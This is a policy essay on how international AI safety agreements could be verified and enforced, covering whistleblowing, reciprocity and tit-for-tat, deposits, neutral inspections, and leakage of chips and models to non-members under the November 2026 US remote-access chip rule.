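Research on better algorithms leaves even fewer traces. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, which found that researchers had developed around half of those innovations with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters this small. But many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so a secret project would eventually need more chips to find out which of its ideas work at scale.

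Scher lists 28 ways to check for banned research, including code reviews by AI, interviews, search warrants and sting operations. Some of these methods aren't ready yet, and he accepts that others may prove undesirable. He estimates informally that a credible legal ban would cut the effort going into frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative. The reduction may not last if AI systems come to do most of the research. Human researchers can go to prison or change their minds, but a secret project could then run many copies of one AI system with hardly any staff.

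A company's internal use of a model is also hard to monitor. Suppose B's developer passes every test and then uses thousands of copies of the model in its own data centre to look for weaknesses in foreign networks. A regulator would have no sale or customer to notice, and inspectors would need to know where every copy was running to check such use. Scher and Thiergart suggest securing the weights so well that they can't leave a particular data centre, and then monitoring that data centre closely.

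#### People who know

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify an agreement. Three use technology: security features in chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. It will probably be possible to evade these until engineers make substantial progress. The other three need much less preparation: whistleblowing, staff interviews and national intelligence. Insiders may reveal what cameras and satellites miss, but nobody knows how well these three methods would work.

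Suppose each person who knows of a secret project independently has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in any month. A project known to 500 people would face a 92% chance of exposure each month. With about 50 people, the chance would be around 22%, the minimum for deterrence in the earlier example. Real projects may choose unusually loyal people or threaten their families, so the true chance could be much lower.

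Governments can make whistleblowing more likely by offering rewards and asylum. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. His proposal would extend asylum to a whistleblower's family. Asylum might matter more than money to an engineer living under the government they would be reporting.

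### Copying the breach or withdrawing a benefit

If A learns that B has skipped its tests, A could retaliate by skipping its own. Suppose each untested model has a 2% chance per year of causing a disaster that crosses borders, and the two risks are independent. B's breach exposes everyone to that 2% risk. If A also skips its tests, the chance of at least one disaster rises to 1 − 0.98², or almost 4%. A's retaliation would therefore nearly double the danger to its own people and to state C, which did nothing wrong.

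Suspending B's access to models, or withholding chips as Belfield's agreement would, punishes B without adding a second untested model.

Suspending access can still do harm. B's hospitals may lose a tool that protects their networks, and B may expel A's inspectors in response. A can limit the damage by exempting security fixes from the suspension and by restoring access only if the inspectors can stay.

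Agreements to limit development are harder to protect without retaliation in kind. In Gan's model, a country that catches its rival secretly restarting development will restart too if recovering its position is worth the extra cost and risk. Fudenberg and Koh likewise find that the threat of a future race can keep two companies from racing now. The threat is believable because a player that does nothing falls behind.

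*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests why a player in that position may become reckless. In the experiment, two players repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moves a player forward 1.5 steps, while a player who chooses safely moves one step and loses a point. The prize is 4 points for each round but 100 for the race. The game lasts nine rounds on average, in which a player who is always unsafe would take 13.5 steps and one who is always safe would take 9. Falling behind drove players towards unsafe development. A government that had just discovered a rival's secret project would have a similar reason to neglect safety.

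A state that resumes training can keep its safety tests. If state R has secretly trained a large model, the agreement could let state A train one as large, but no larger, and still require A to test it. This would raise the danger, since tests don't catch everything, but much less than an unlimited race would. This permission would also give R less reason to cheat, because R would know that A could match any lead R gained.

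### Tit-for-tat and mistaken accusations

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs to play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against each other. If both players cooperated, each got 3 points, and if both defected, each got 1. If only one defected, it got 5 and the other got nothing. The winner was tit-for-tat, a very short program from Anatol Rapoport that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 62 entries. Tit-for-tat won again, although entrants had the chance to design programs to beat it.

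Tit-for-tat never outscores its opponent in a single match, but it won Axelrod's tournaments because it scored well with many different programs, while more aggressive programs lowered each other's scores. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), Axelrod attributed its success to four properties. It never defects first, responds to a defection immediately, forgives as soon as the other player cooperates again, and is easy to understand. An AI agreement could copy these by keeping a member's access open until it breaks the rules, closing access promptly when it does, reopening it once the member complies, and publishing this procedure in advance.

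In the original tournaments, though, the programs always knew what the other player had done. Suppose A and B both play tit-for-tat, and in the first month A's inspectors wrongly report that B skipped its tests.

| Month | What A does | What B does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives access | Runs the tests, but A believes it didn't |
| 2 | Withholds access | Runs the tests |
| 3 | Gives access | Skips the tests |
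| 4 | Withholds access | Runs the tests |

This continues indefinitely. On Axelrod's scoring, each side averages 2.5 points a month instead of the 3 it would get if both cooperated. Another mistake could restore cooperation, or leave both sides defecting for 1 point a month each.

Jianzhong Wu and Axelrod later reran the second tournament's programs with a 1% chance of error in each move. They found two useful changes to tit-for-tat. A generous player leaves some defections unanswered, which breaks the cycle but encourages cheating if done too often. A contrite player accepts punishment for its own mistake without retaliating. Contrition is harder for governments, because in the example B would first have to persuade A that the mistake was A's.

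False alarms could easily outnumber real violations. Suppose inspectors check 1,000 sites, 20 of which are breaking the rules. If the check catches 90% of violators but also wrongly flags 5% of honest sites, it will flag 18 violators and 49 honest sites, so 73% of the accusations will be false. If the inspectors then run a second, independent check of the same quality on the flagged sites, about 16 violators and two or three honest sites will remain. Reducing false accusations in this way is the main practical value of having several methods of verification. But the second check helps little if the same fault affects both, as when two intelligence agencies rely on the same informant.

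### When there may be no later round

Reciprocity works through what happens next. Some breaches can change the future so much that A can no longer respond.

In the original example, A responds after three periods and B complies. Suppose there is a chance q that B's secret project has given it a lasting lead by the time A responds. If it has, A's response would not hurt B, which would keep gaining 2 in every period. B then complies only if q is below about 8.6%. If A could respond after a single period, B would comply as long as q was below about 26%. Faster detection therefore helps even when B might gain a lasting lead, but if that lead were nearly certain, no later punishment would deter B.

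A disaster can end the game for both sides. If the chance of one were 5% in every period whatever B did, B would have less reason to worry about losses far in the future, so A would have to respond within two periods instead of three. If B's own cheating creates the danger, B may hold back to protect itself, as the companies do in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But that danger won't deter a government that thinks its secret project is safe.

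States need to check the most dangerous steps before anyone takes them. For example, they could require inspectors to approve a large training run in advance, while other states can still object. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests comparing agreements by how much the first state to defect would improve its chance of winning the race. An agreement that only lets members observe each other may look unstable by this standard, because a state could suddenly expel the inspectors and restart. Chips that block prohibited training could slow that state down if it couldn't remove the controls.

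### Graduated responses, deposits and neutral fact-finding

Baker and colleagues suggest a series of responses to unclear evidence. The members first ask for an explanation. If they don't get a good one, they investigate the particular site or staff, then use more intrusive methods, such as reading the developer's code. In an extreme case, they can demand that the state switch off some or all of its AI data centres while they investigate. They can also impose part of a penalty on uncertain evidence, which stops a state from building up a large violation out of many small, ambiguous ones.

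B may still be cheating while these steps are under way. If A becomes suspicious after one month and has to act by the end of the third, it could allow B one week to explain and three weeks for an investigation, leaving a month for a decision. A precautionary pause gives everyone more time because B can't use the data centres while they are off, but it doesn't stop B from using a hidden site.

A pause would be expensive for an honest state. At $2 an hour to rent an H100, a price Baker and colleagues use in one calculation, 10,000 idle chips cost $480,000 a day. If the investigation found nothing, the state or group that demanded the pause could cover that cost. This would discourage frivolous accusations, but it might also keep a poor member from making a justified one, so paying from a common fund would be fairer.

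Deposits would make the penalty larger. Each member could place money with a neutral holder, get it back with interest when the agreement ended, and lose it after a proven breach. In the original example, where B cheats if A takes four periods to respond, a deposit of about 0.5 would be enough to make B comply. This is a quarter of what B gains from one period of cheating. If A took twelve periods, the deposit would have to be about 41, or more than twenty periods of gains. Deposits can make up for slightly slow inspections but not for very poor ones. They also can't outweigh a permanent military lead, and a state that distrusts the holder won't pay.

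The risk of losing a deposit over a false accusation makes neutral fact-finding more important. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention lets parties respond to a material breach, but they still need to establish that one took place. The International Atomic Energy Agency does this kind of work for nuclear materials, and *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines which of its methods might apply to AI. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that rival states would build and guard together. Inspectors could run programs there to examine B's records without either government seeing the other's secrets.

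A neutral body can only help if states use it and wait for its findings. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but no government has ever done so, according to Scher. Asking for an inspection is a public accusation, and it would embarrass the accuser if the inspectors found nothing. Random inspections avoid this because nobody has to accuse anyone. For smaller doubts, governments could ask questions privately, perhaps through something like the US-China incident channel.

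The invasion of Iraq shows that a powerful state may act on a suspected breach before inspectors finish their work. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and had found no active programme to build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons when the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The invaders later found no stockpiles either. The inspectors had been asking for more time but could not delay the invasion. An AI agreement could at least require a neutral finding before members impose sanctions or a party loses its deposit, so that a government acting alone could withdraw only the benefits it provides.

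B could also try to keep the fact-finders out. Baker and colleagues note that members could presume a violation if a state refuses to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. Inspectors then wouldn't have to prove what is inside a building they can't enter. But B might have an honest reason to refuse, such as a military laboratory next door. Members could first offer B another way to show compliance, such as letting sensors measure the building's power use, and suspend its access if it refused that too.

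## How restricted chips and models reach non-members

Restricted chips and models can reach non-members even when every member of an AI agreement keeps its promises. A non-member that can already get much of what members get through this leakage has less reason to join. Its developers may also obtain a dangerous model, or the chips to train one, although the members had agreed to keep both under control.

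Delaying a model's spread to non-members does much more to preserve the incentive to join than to keep dangerous capabilities from them. Suppose C gets a model six months after the members do. In the meantime, C's hospitals have to defend their networks with older tools, so membership is still worth something. But a model that can help a novice make a pathogen is just as dangerous when it arrives six months late. The members can use those months to prepare, for example by repairing software or stocking medicines, but C still gets the capability.

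### Leakage in the ten-state example

In the original ten-state example, access made joining worthwhile from the eighth member onwards. Now suppose that a state that stays out still gets a share s of the access it would have had as the kth member. Joining then adds only the rest of that access, so the state joins if

1 + 0.5k(1 − s) ≥ 5, or k ≥ 8/(1 − s).

| Share of the access that outsiders get | Members needed | Tenth state's gain from joining |
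|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 1 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 10 | 0 |
| 30% | More than ten | −0.5 |
| 50% | More than ten | −1.5 |

If 20% of the access leaks, all ten states have to join, and the tenth does no better by joining than by staying out. Above 20%, even ten members are not enough, because each would do better by leaving. The members could respond by making access more valuable or the tests less burdensome. If half the access leaked, it would have to be worth 8 to each of the ten members instead of 5, or the burden of the tests on each would have to fall from 5 to 3.5.

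The example assumes that every outsider gets the same share, but a state with good engineers, its own data centres and reliable power can do far more with a downloaded model than a state that has frequent power cuts. Leakage therefore gives the most capable states the strongest reason to stay out, and those are the states whose developers the members most want to test.

The example also assumes that leaked access is as good as the same amount of legitimate access. In practice, a state that relies on smuggled chips gets no repairs from the manufacturer, and one that rents access through an intermediary may lose it overnight. Some governments would pay a good deal to avoid those problems. On the other hand, the example leaves out the harm that leakage does to members, who would face more danger from every untested model that outsiders built with leaked technology.

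The share of restricted chips and models that reaches non-members depends on which states have joined. If Malaysia hosts the chips that outsiders rent, the share falls when Malaysia joins and checks the customers of its data centres. The members might therefore gain more from recruiting Malaysia early than from recruiting a state with a small frontier developer.

### Open models, copied answers and stolen weights

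Once a developer has published a model's weights, members can't withhold that model from C. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July, UK AISI put the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

A more recent comparison covers Chinese models, which are mostly open because most of China's leading developers publish their best models. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that, across dozens of tests, Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. That average can hide large differences between tasks. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) mentions a joint American and British assessment that found the Chinese open model Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the newest American models at cyber tasks.

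A member with hosted access stays about four months ahead as long as developers keep releasing better closed models, so its advantage doesn't disappear after four months. This advantage matters most in fields such as network defence, where an attacker may have the newer model, and least in routine office work.

Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, helps explain why the gap is so small. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China. According to Heffernan, the institute calculated that this should give American developers a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation erases roughly half of that lead. The exact share is doubtful because published research and clever engineering also help developers who are behind catch up.

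The companies disagree about how much distillation has taken place. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Anthropic said in September it had disrupted unauthorised distillation by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot. OpenAI linked part of a similar effort to people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot has attributed Kimi K3's gains to design changes and denied that they came from distillation.

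Distillation is a problem for an agreement because it starts with hosted access, the reward that seemed easiest to withdraw. If A opens its models to twenty member states, developers in C can look for accounts in twenty more countries. If A later closes those accounts, C's developers still have the answers they collected. Members would need common rules for checking customers and spotting suspicious volumes of requests, because developers in C could otherwise get access through the least careful member.

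Nobody outside the intelligence agencies is likely to have a good measurement of stolen weights, since a successful thief has good reason to keep quiet. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* says theft could narrow the capability gap, but its estimates cover only compute. It also notes that a company needs a lot of compute to offer a stolen or distilled model to many users. Chip controls can therefore limit how widely C uses a stolen model, though a small group with a harmful purpose may need only a few chips.

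According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the US Commerce Department's new rule on rented compute also removed one legal barrier to transferring model weights by formally abolishing the Biden administration's export control on them. The department had already said in 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the framework that contained this control.

### Diverted chips

Smugglers can send chips to C through a buyer in a third country who hides the real customer. ChinaTalk gave the secrecy of this trade and uncertainty about how much compute China rents as the two main reasons why nobody can estimate China's compute precisely.

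The Institute for Progress nevertheless forecast, before the November rule, that smuggled chips would provide 7% of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports that the institute forecast China's total compute in 2027 at 8.8 million H100-equivalents. If the 7% applies to this total, China would have about 600,000 smuggled H100-equivalents.

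That figure is well within the roughly one million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten thought investigators would fail to trace. But neither figure confirms the other, because many untraced chips may have lawful owners.

A single intermediary can handle a large number of chips. ChinaTalk reports that the Commerce and Justice departments have confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a company that reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Whatever the investigators conclude, an agreement that relied on sellers to know their direct customers would be unlikely to catch chips diverted further down the supply chain.

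### Rented compute in third countries

ChinaTalk estimates that chips rented in other countries provided about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026. Rented chips matter more for frontier training because they tend to be in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. Chinese developers rent about a third of the compute they can use to train their most advanced models, and the rented portion is equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s.

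The Institute for Progress has similar figures. According to ServerNews, the institute put China's rented compute in 2026 at 1 million H100-equivalents out of 4.6 million, or 22%, and expected the rented amount to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Neither estimate is very secure. As recently as April, ChinaTalk put the rented share at more than a third of China's compute.

Epoch AI tracks overseas data centres with links to Chinese tenants. By ChinaTalk's count, about 94% of the compute in these data centres is at three sites in Johor, a Malaysian state next to Singapore. This concentration should make renting much easier to police than smuggling, because inspectors from one country could visit most of the known capacity in a few days. But tenants might then move to places nobody is tracking.

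A gap in the American rules let Chinese companies rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. In October 2023 the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the rule didn't specify whether a Chinese company that rented the chips counted as such an entity. Data centres then multiplied in neighbouring countries.

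### The November 2026 rule

In mid-November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule to close this gap, and it took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) says the rule aligns the protections on remote access with the existing controls on physical shipments. Its main requirements are:

- **Chip sellers** need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives certain companies more than a set amount of compute. The rule covers companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran.
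- **Data centres** have to show sellers that they have checked who owns and controls their customers. If a data centre can't or won't do this, BIS presumes that the seller knew about the restricted use unless the seller resolves the doubt first.
- **Existing providers** need a licence to keep serving these companies. Lin gives their deadline as 17 February 2027.
- **Five countries** (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) now need licences for most shipments of advanced chips, whoever the final user is. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments monthly.

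BIS sets the compute limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is twice its peak rate of multiply-and-add operations, in trillions per second, times the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 15,832, so it takes 758 H100s to pass the limit, or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s.

Suppose a data centre in Johor rents 500 H100s to a Singapore company with a Chinese parent, and a linked data centre in Indonesia rents the same company another 300. The rule adds the two rentals together and covers companies with a Chinese parent, so the total of 800 requires a licence. If the company rented only 700 in total, the rule's data centre control wouldn't apply, though the separate controls on the five countries still could.

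A limit of 758 chips is low for a commercial developer that wants to compete at the frontier. It would be far too high to enforce the MIRI draft's ban on large training runs, because 758 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 15 days. BIS aims to slow Chinese developers down, whereas the MIRI draft would stop everyone at a fixed point, so a number of chips that is harmless under the BIS scheme would violate the draft.

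#### What the rule leaves out

The rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States, because their chips have never left the country. A Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia, although ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this. The rule also exempts compute that a company uses only to recommend products or content. ChinaTalk thinks this exemption could matter a lot. The operator of the two largest Johor sites gets 69% of its revenue from one company, probably ByteDance, that has a short-video platform. Officials might struggle to confirm that the chips are used only to rank videos.

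Enforcement will also depend on politics in Washington. BIS says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which suggests that others in the government supported it more than the Commerce Department did. A week later, Trump persuaded Nvidia's board to bring back Jensen Huang, a prominent opponent of chip controls on China, who had resigned as chief executive earlier that month.

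The legal basis is uncertain too. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had advised that its rules didn't cover the service of providing computing power. BIS had also pressed Congress for a law giving it this authority. The House passed a bill in January, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, but it was still only a proposal in November.

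BIS now says that the 2023 rule always covered chips in data centres where a Chinese company remotely used more than half of the compute. It advises companies that read the rule differently to report themselves. A government considering an AI agreement would have good reason to demand protection against this kind of reinterpretation. If an agreement bars members from supplying chips "for" outsiders without mentioning rentals, the members will argue later about whether rentals count, so they should settle the question when they draft the text.

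#### How the rule treats partners

The rule lists Singapore as a place with a high risk of diversion, even though Singapore belongs to Pax Silica and had just signed its San Francisco Declaration. Holland & Knight adds that the United Arab Emirates, another signatory, now needs licences except for transactions between preapproved organisations.

The conditions for the five countries come close to a reciprocity rule. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that when BIS decides on a licence, it will consider how well the country's export controls work and how closely its officials cooperate with American enforcement. Malaysia could therefore improve its companies' chances of getting a licence by checking the Johor data centres itself.

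But BIS doesn't promise Malaysia anything in return. It hasn't set a standard the country could meet to earn an exemption, and it can judge each application as it likes. It is more explicit about penalties. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that countries tolerating evasion may face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower export-control status.

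An agreement could require Malaysia to check the ownership of every large data-centre tenant and admit auditors, and in return let its data centres buy chips without individual licences. Malaysia would lose some Chinese business, so easier access to chips would have to be worth more than the lost rent. The United States would have less discretion over chip sales, but it would gain auditors at the sites where most of the known leakage takes place.

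### China's response

China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). Its commerce ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between the US and Chinese presidents, and promised countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

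The Business Times describes that consensus as partly tacit. The United States would hold off on new technology restrictions, and China would keep critical minerals flowing. These reciprocal terms were unwritten, and each side already thought the other was giving too little. American officials had complained that shipments of rare earth magnets were smaller and slower than expected. Once the new rule came out, China could call it a breach, while the United States could say it was only closing a gap in its existing restrictions.

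China didn't retaliate immediately. It had suspended export controls on gallium, germanium, antimony and other materials for a year from November 2025. It extended the suspension rather than let it lapse, but only from 28 November 2026 to 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026).

The short extension lets China see how strictly BIS enforces the rule before deciding how to respond. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, says in The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* that the response will depend on the effect on Chinese companies. This is more cautious than tit-for-tat, and it suits a situation where the other side may not carry out its threat. It also leaves American manufacturers unsure whether they will have gallium in February.

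### Do the controls buy time?

ChinaTalk estimated how much the rule would delay Chinese companies in reaching a given amount of frontier compute. For every 10 percentage points of China's rented compute that the rule actually stops, it estimated a delay of a little over a month by the end of 2028. Stopping half would delay them by a little over five months, and stopping a fifth by a little over two. The gap between the models themselves would probably widen by less, since distillation and theft don't depend only on compute.

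The rule may already be affecting some companies. According to Lin, a person familiar with Moonshot's operations said the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas compute. Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November, but the model may now arrive in 2027. The rule can't explain all of that delay, because it took effect only in the second half of November.

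Critics of the controls argue that the restrictions push China to build a supply chain that the United States can't cut off. Investors seemed to agree, since shares in two Chinese AI developers fell by more than 6% after BIS released the November rule, while those of the chipmaker SMIC rose by as much as 9%. Huawei has also moved its next training chip up to early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. It announced that change before the November rule, but previous controls may well have encouraged it.

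China still lags far behind in AI chips. ServerNews cites an Epoch AI estimate that the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will have less than 4% of the computing power of those Nvidia ships, mainly because of a shortage of advanced memory. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 will be a critical year for showing whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs.

It is also unclear whether looser controls would keep China dependent on American chips. Since January the United States has considered licences for China to buy the H200, a less advanced Nvidia chip. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC in November that few orders had come in because China was trying to build its own chips, The Straits Times reported. Bessent had reason to stress this because he was defending the controls. But if he is right, China wants independence whether or not it can buy American chips, and the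 controls affect how soon it becomes independent more than whether it does.

So the controls probably delay Chinese developers by some months now, but they probably also shorten the period in which the United States can use chips as leverage. Suppose China would need ten years to become self-sufficient in chips if it could buy them freely, and eight years under strict controls. The controls would slow Chinese developers for eight years, but the United States would lose the last two years in which it could offer chips in return for safety duties. That is a reasonable trade for a government that expects the most dangerous models within eight years and plans to use the time to negotiate or to improve safety. A government that only wants to stay ahead would do badly from it, because its lead would shrink once China had its own chips.

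Under the present controls, the United States makes little use of its leverage while it lasts. BIS will review licence applications case by case for data centres that serve Chinese companies, but its rule doesn't guarantee a licence to a developer that passes safety tests. Zhipu therefore has a reason to find other chips, but no new reason to test its models. An offer of licensed compute in monitored data centres, in return for tests that American and Chinese institutes both accept, would give it a reason to test. The United States might reject such an offer on military grounds, since the same chips could train models for the Chinese army.

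### Open models as a public good

Much of this leakage is deliberate. A published model is close to what economists call a public good, because nobody can be kept from using it and one person's copy leaves no less for others. Members could provide this good themselves instead of treating every open model as a loophole in the agreement.

Universities could study how a published model works, and poor states could keep their copies permanently. Publication would also avoid the arguments over "trusted partners", since nobody would need to keep a list of them. But someone has to pay for training. China's six leading AI companies, most of which publish their best models, together earn only about 10% as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours. Members could jointly fund models that no company would profit from, such as ones that work well in Kiswahili or Telugu.

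Publishing models would reduce the reward for joining, but careful timing could keep the loss small. If open models from elsewhere are about four months behind, a member that publishes an eight-month-old model gives outsiders one that has passed the agreed tests but is no more capable than what they can already download. Members would still get the newest models first.

The tests would have to cover what a user could do without the safeguards, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model to remove them. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen when it was new could still do so eight months later, so members shouldn't publish it then, even if that leaves a poor state without a good model of its own. They could instead give that state hosted access or publish a smaller model for the task it needs, such as reading X-rays.

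If a developer in a non-member country publishes the weights of a dangerous model, the members can only fix the weaknesses the model can exploit and try to persuade that country to test the next one. The developer might accept tests in return for compute it can't get elsewhere, but the members would have to make the offer before it published the weights.
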